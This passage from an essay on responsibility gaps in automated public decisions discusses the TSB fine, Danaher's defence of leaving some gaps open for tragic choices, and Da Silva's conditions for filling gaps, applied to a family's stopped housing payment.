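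British banking shows how a named owner can be more than a scapegoat. Each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of her responsibilities, and regulators can penalise her if something goes wrong in her area and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. Unlike the unpopular team member, he had the seniority to demand better evidence from the supplier, and the regulator fined him for his own failure to act rather than just for being the named owner.

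### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

All these proposals assume that people should close responsibility gaps wherever they can. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman notes that some people accept that gaps exist but don't think we need to be so concerned. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome.

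Danaher's argument is about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. For example, a doctor can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old. Drawing on Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, Danaher argues that her obligation to the patient she doesn't save remains, even though she can't save both and even if saving the younger one does more good. Williams thought that moral conflicts resemble conflicts between desires more than conflicts between beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, learning the truth removes one of them, but someone who would love both a holiday in Aruba and a summer in New York will still regret whichever she gives up.

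Danaher describes three ways of coping:

- Illusionism: people persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic. This spares them distress, but they avoid the truth.
- Delegation: they let someone else choose. This person may then suffer instead, like the moderators who look at disturbing posts so that other Facebook users don't have to.
- Responsibilisation: they make the choice and accept responsibility for it. This develops their moral agency, but others may blame them unfairly for a choice that had no good answer.

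As far as anyone knows, machines don't suffer when they make such choices, so delegating to a machine spares people the burden without passing it to someone else. But this works only if nobody then traces the responsibility back to the people who delegated, so Danaher concludes that the resulting gap is sometimes a good thing.

One objection is that people still choose to delegate. Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are just as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher grants that they are responsible for the decision to delegate, but says that delegating may be blameless even if the choice being delegated is tragic. He also replies that nobody should have to bear blame for a tragic choice.

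This last reply is plausible, but it weakens the claim that Danaher is defending a gap. If blame for a tragic choice would be unfair, nobody deserves it, so there is no gap when nobody is blamed. Danaher may still be right that people will demand a culprit, and that this demand is easier to resist when a machine makes the choice.

Companies could also abuse the argument. Alan Rubel and colleagues accuse Facebook of using the complexity of its own system as an excuse for allowing advertisers to target antisemites. Danaher answers that people should openly discuss whether a choice really is tragic before they delegate it. He would use social insurance funds to compensate people for serious unexpected harm. The legal review site Jotwell notes that he focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability, so his argument doesn't imply that victims should go uncompensated.

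It also doesn't apply to the family's letter, because stopping a payment over an outdated entry is a mistake rather than a tragic choice. The choice would be tragic if the office could afford to help only 90 of 100 equally needy families.

### When is a gap worth filling?

Da Silva also thinks that people should leave some gaps open, but for a different reason. As he uses the term, someone fills a gap when she is not fully responsible for a harm but does what a fully responsible person would have to do, such as apologise or pay. This can be burdensome and unfair to her, so he thinks it is appropriate only under six conditions. The table applies them to the case in which the tax authority sent a false figure and nobody was at fault.

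| Da Silva's condition | The family's stopped payment |
|---|---|
| The harm at stake is more than trivial | Met, since the family could lose its home. (In his example of a trivial harm, a film rental costs up to a dollar too much.) |
| The gap is unavoidable, or there are reasons to let it arise | Met if the agents help enough other families. Otherwise the office should avoid the gap |
| Someone is able to address the harm | Met for the arrears, and for the missing reason if the records exist |
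| Doing so serves a purpose of responsibility, such as compensation or apology | Met for repayment, reasons and an apology, but not for a bare desire to see someone suffer |
| There are reasons to call on a particular person or organisation | Met for the head of housing, but not for the clerk at the counter |
| No other acceptable means would serve the purpose | Not met for the arrears if a no-fault fund pays them. Probably met for the reasons, which a fund doesn't supply |

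By these conditions, nobody has to take responsibility for the arrears if a fund covers them, but the head of housing should still explain what happened and apologise. The conditions are useful because they separate these tasks. They don't provide a way to weigh the benefit to the family against the burden on the head of housing, and Da Silva leaves open which purposes of responsibility are essential.

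### Which gaps could stay open?

Both arguments apply most clearly to culpability. Da Silva's conditions also cover answerability, but he treats public accountability and active responsibility as separate problems, so his conditions give the office no reason to stop checking its register.

Danaher's argument does apply to active responsibility, because he thinks much of the benefit comes from telling people beforehand that a tragic choice is not theirs to make. But he would delegate only to a system that people have good reason to trust and that takes account of the conflicting values, and he warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices. The official may stop agonising over which ten families lose out, but somebody still has to make sure that the system works.

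Danaher also defends leaving some answerability gaps open. An algorithm can make a trade-off painfully explicit, as happened with risk scores in American criminal courts, where researchers showed that different standards of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. Danaher suggests that an opaque system is sometimes better because it makes a decision without revealing how it weighed the values. This might comfort the official, but neither the families who lose out nor the council could tell a tragic choice from a mistake, although Danaher wants an open discussion before anyone delegates.

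Confidential incident reporting in aviation is a better reason to withhold some explanations, because it helps prevent accidents. For the ten families, a lottery would often be better than an opaque system. Danaher accepts lotteries when claims are equal, but wants a machine to weigh the considerations when claims are unequal. If 100 families were equally needy, the office could hold a draw and tell the ten who missed out exactly why, and the council could check that the draw was fair.
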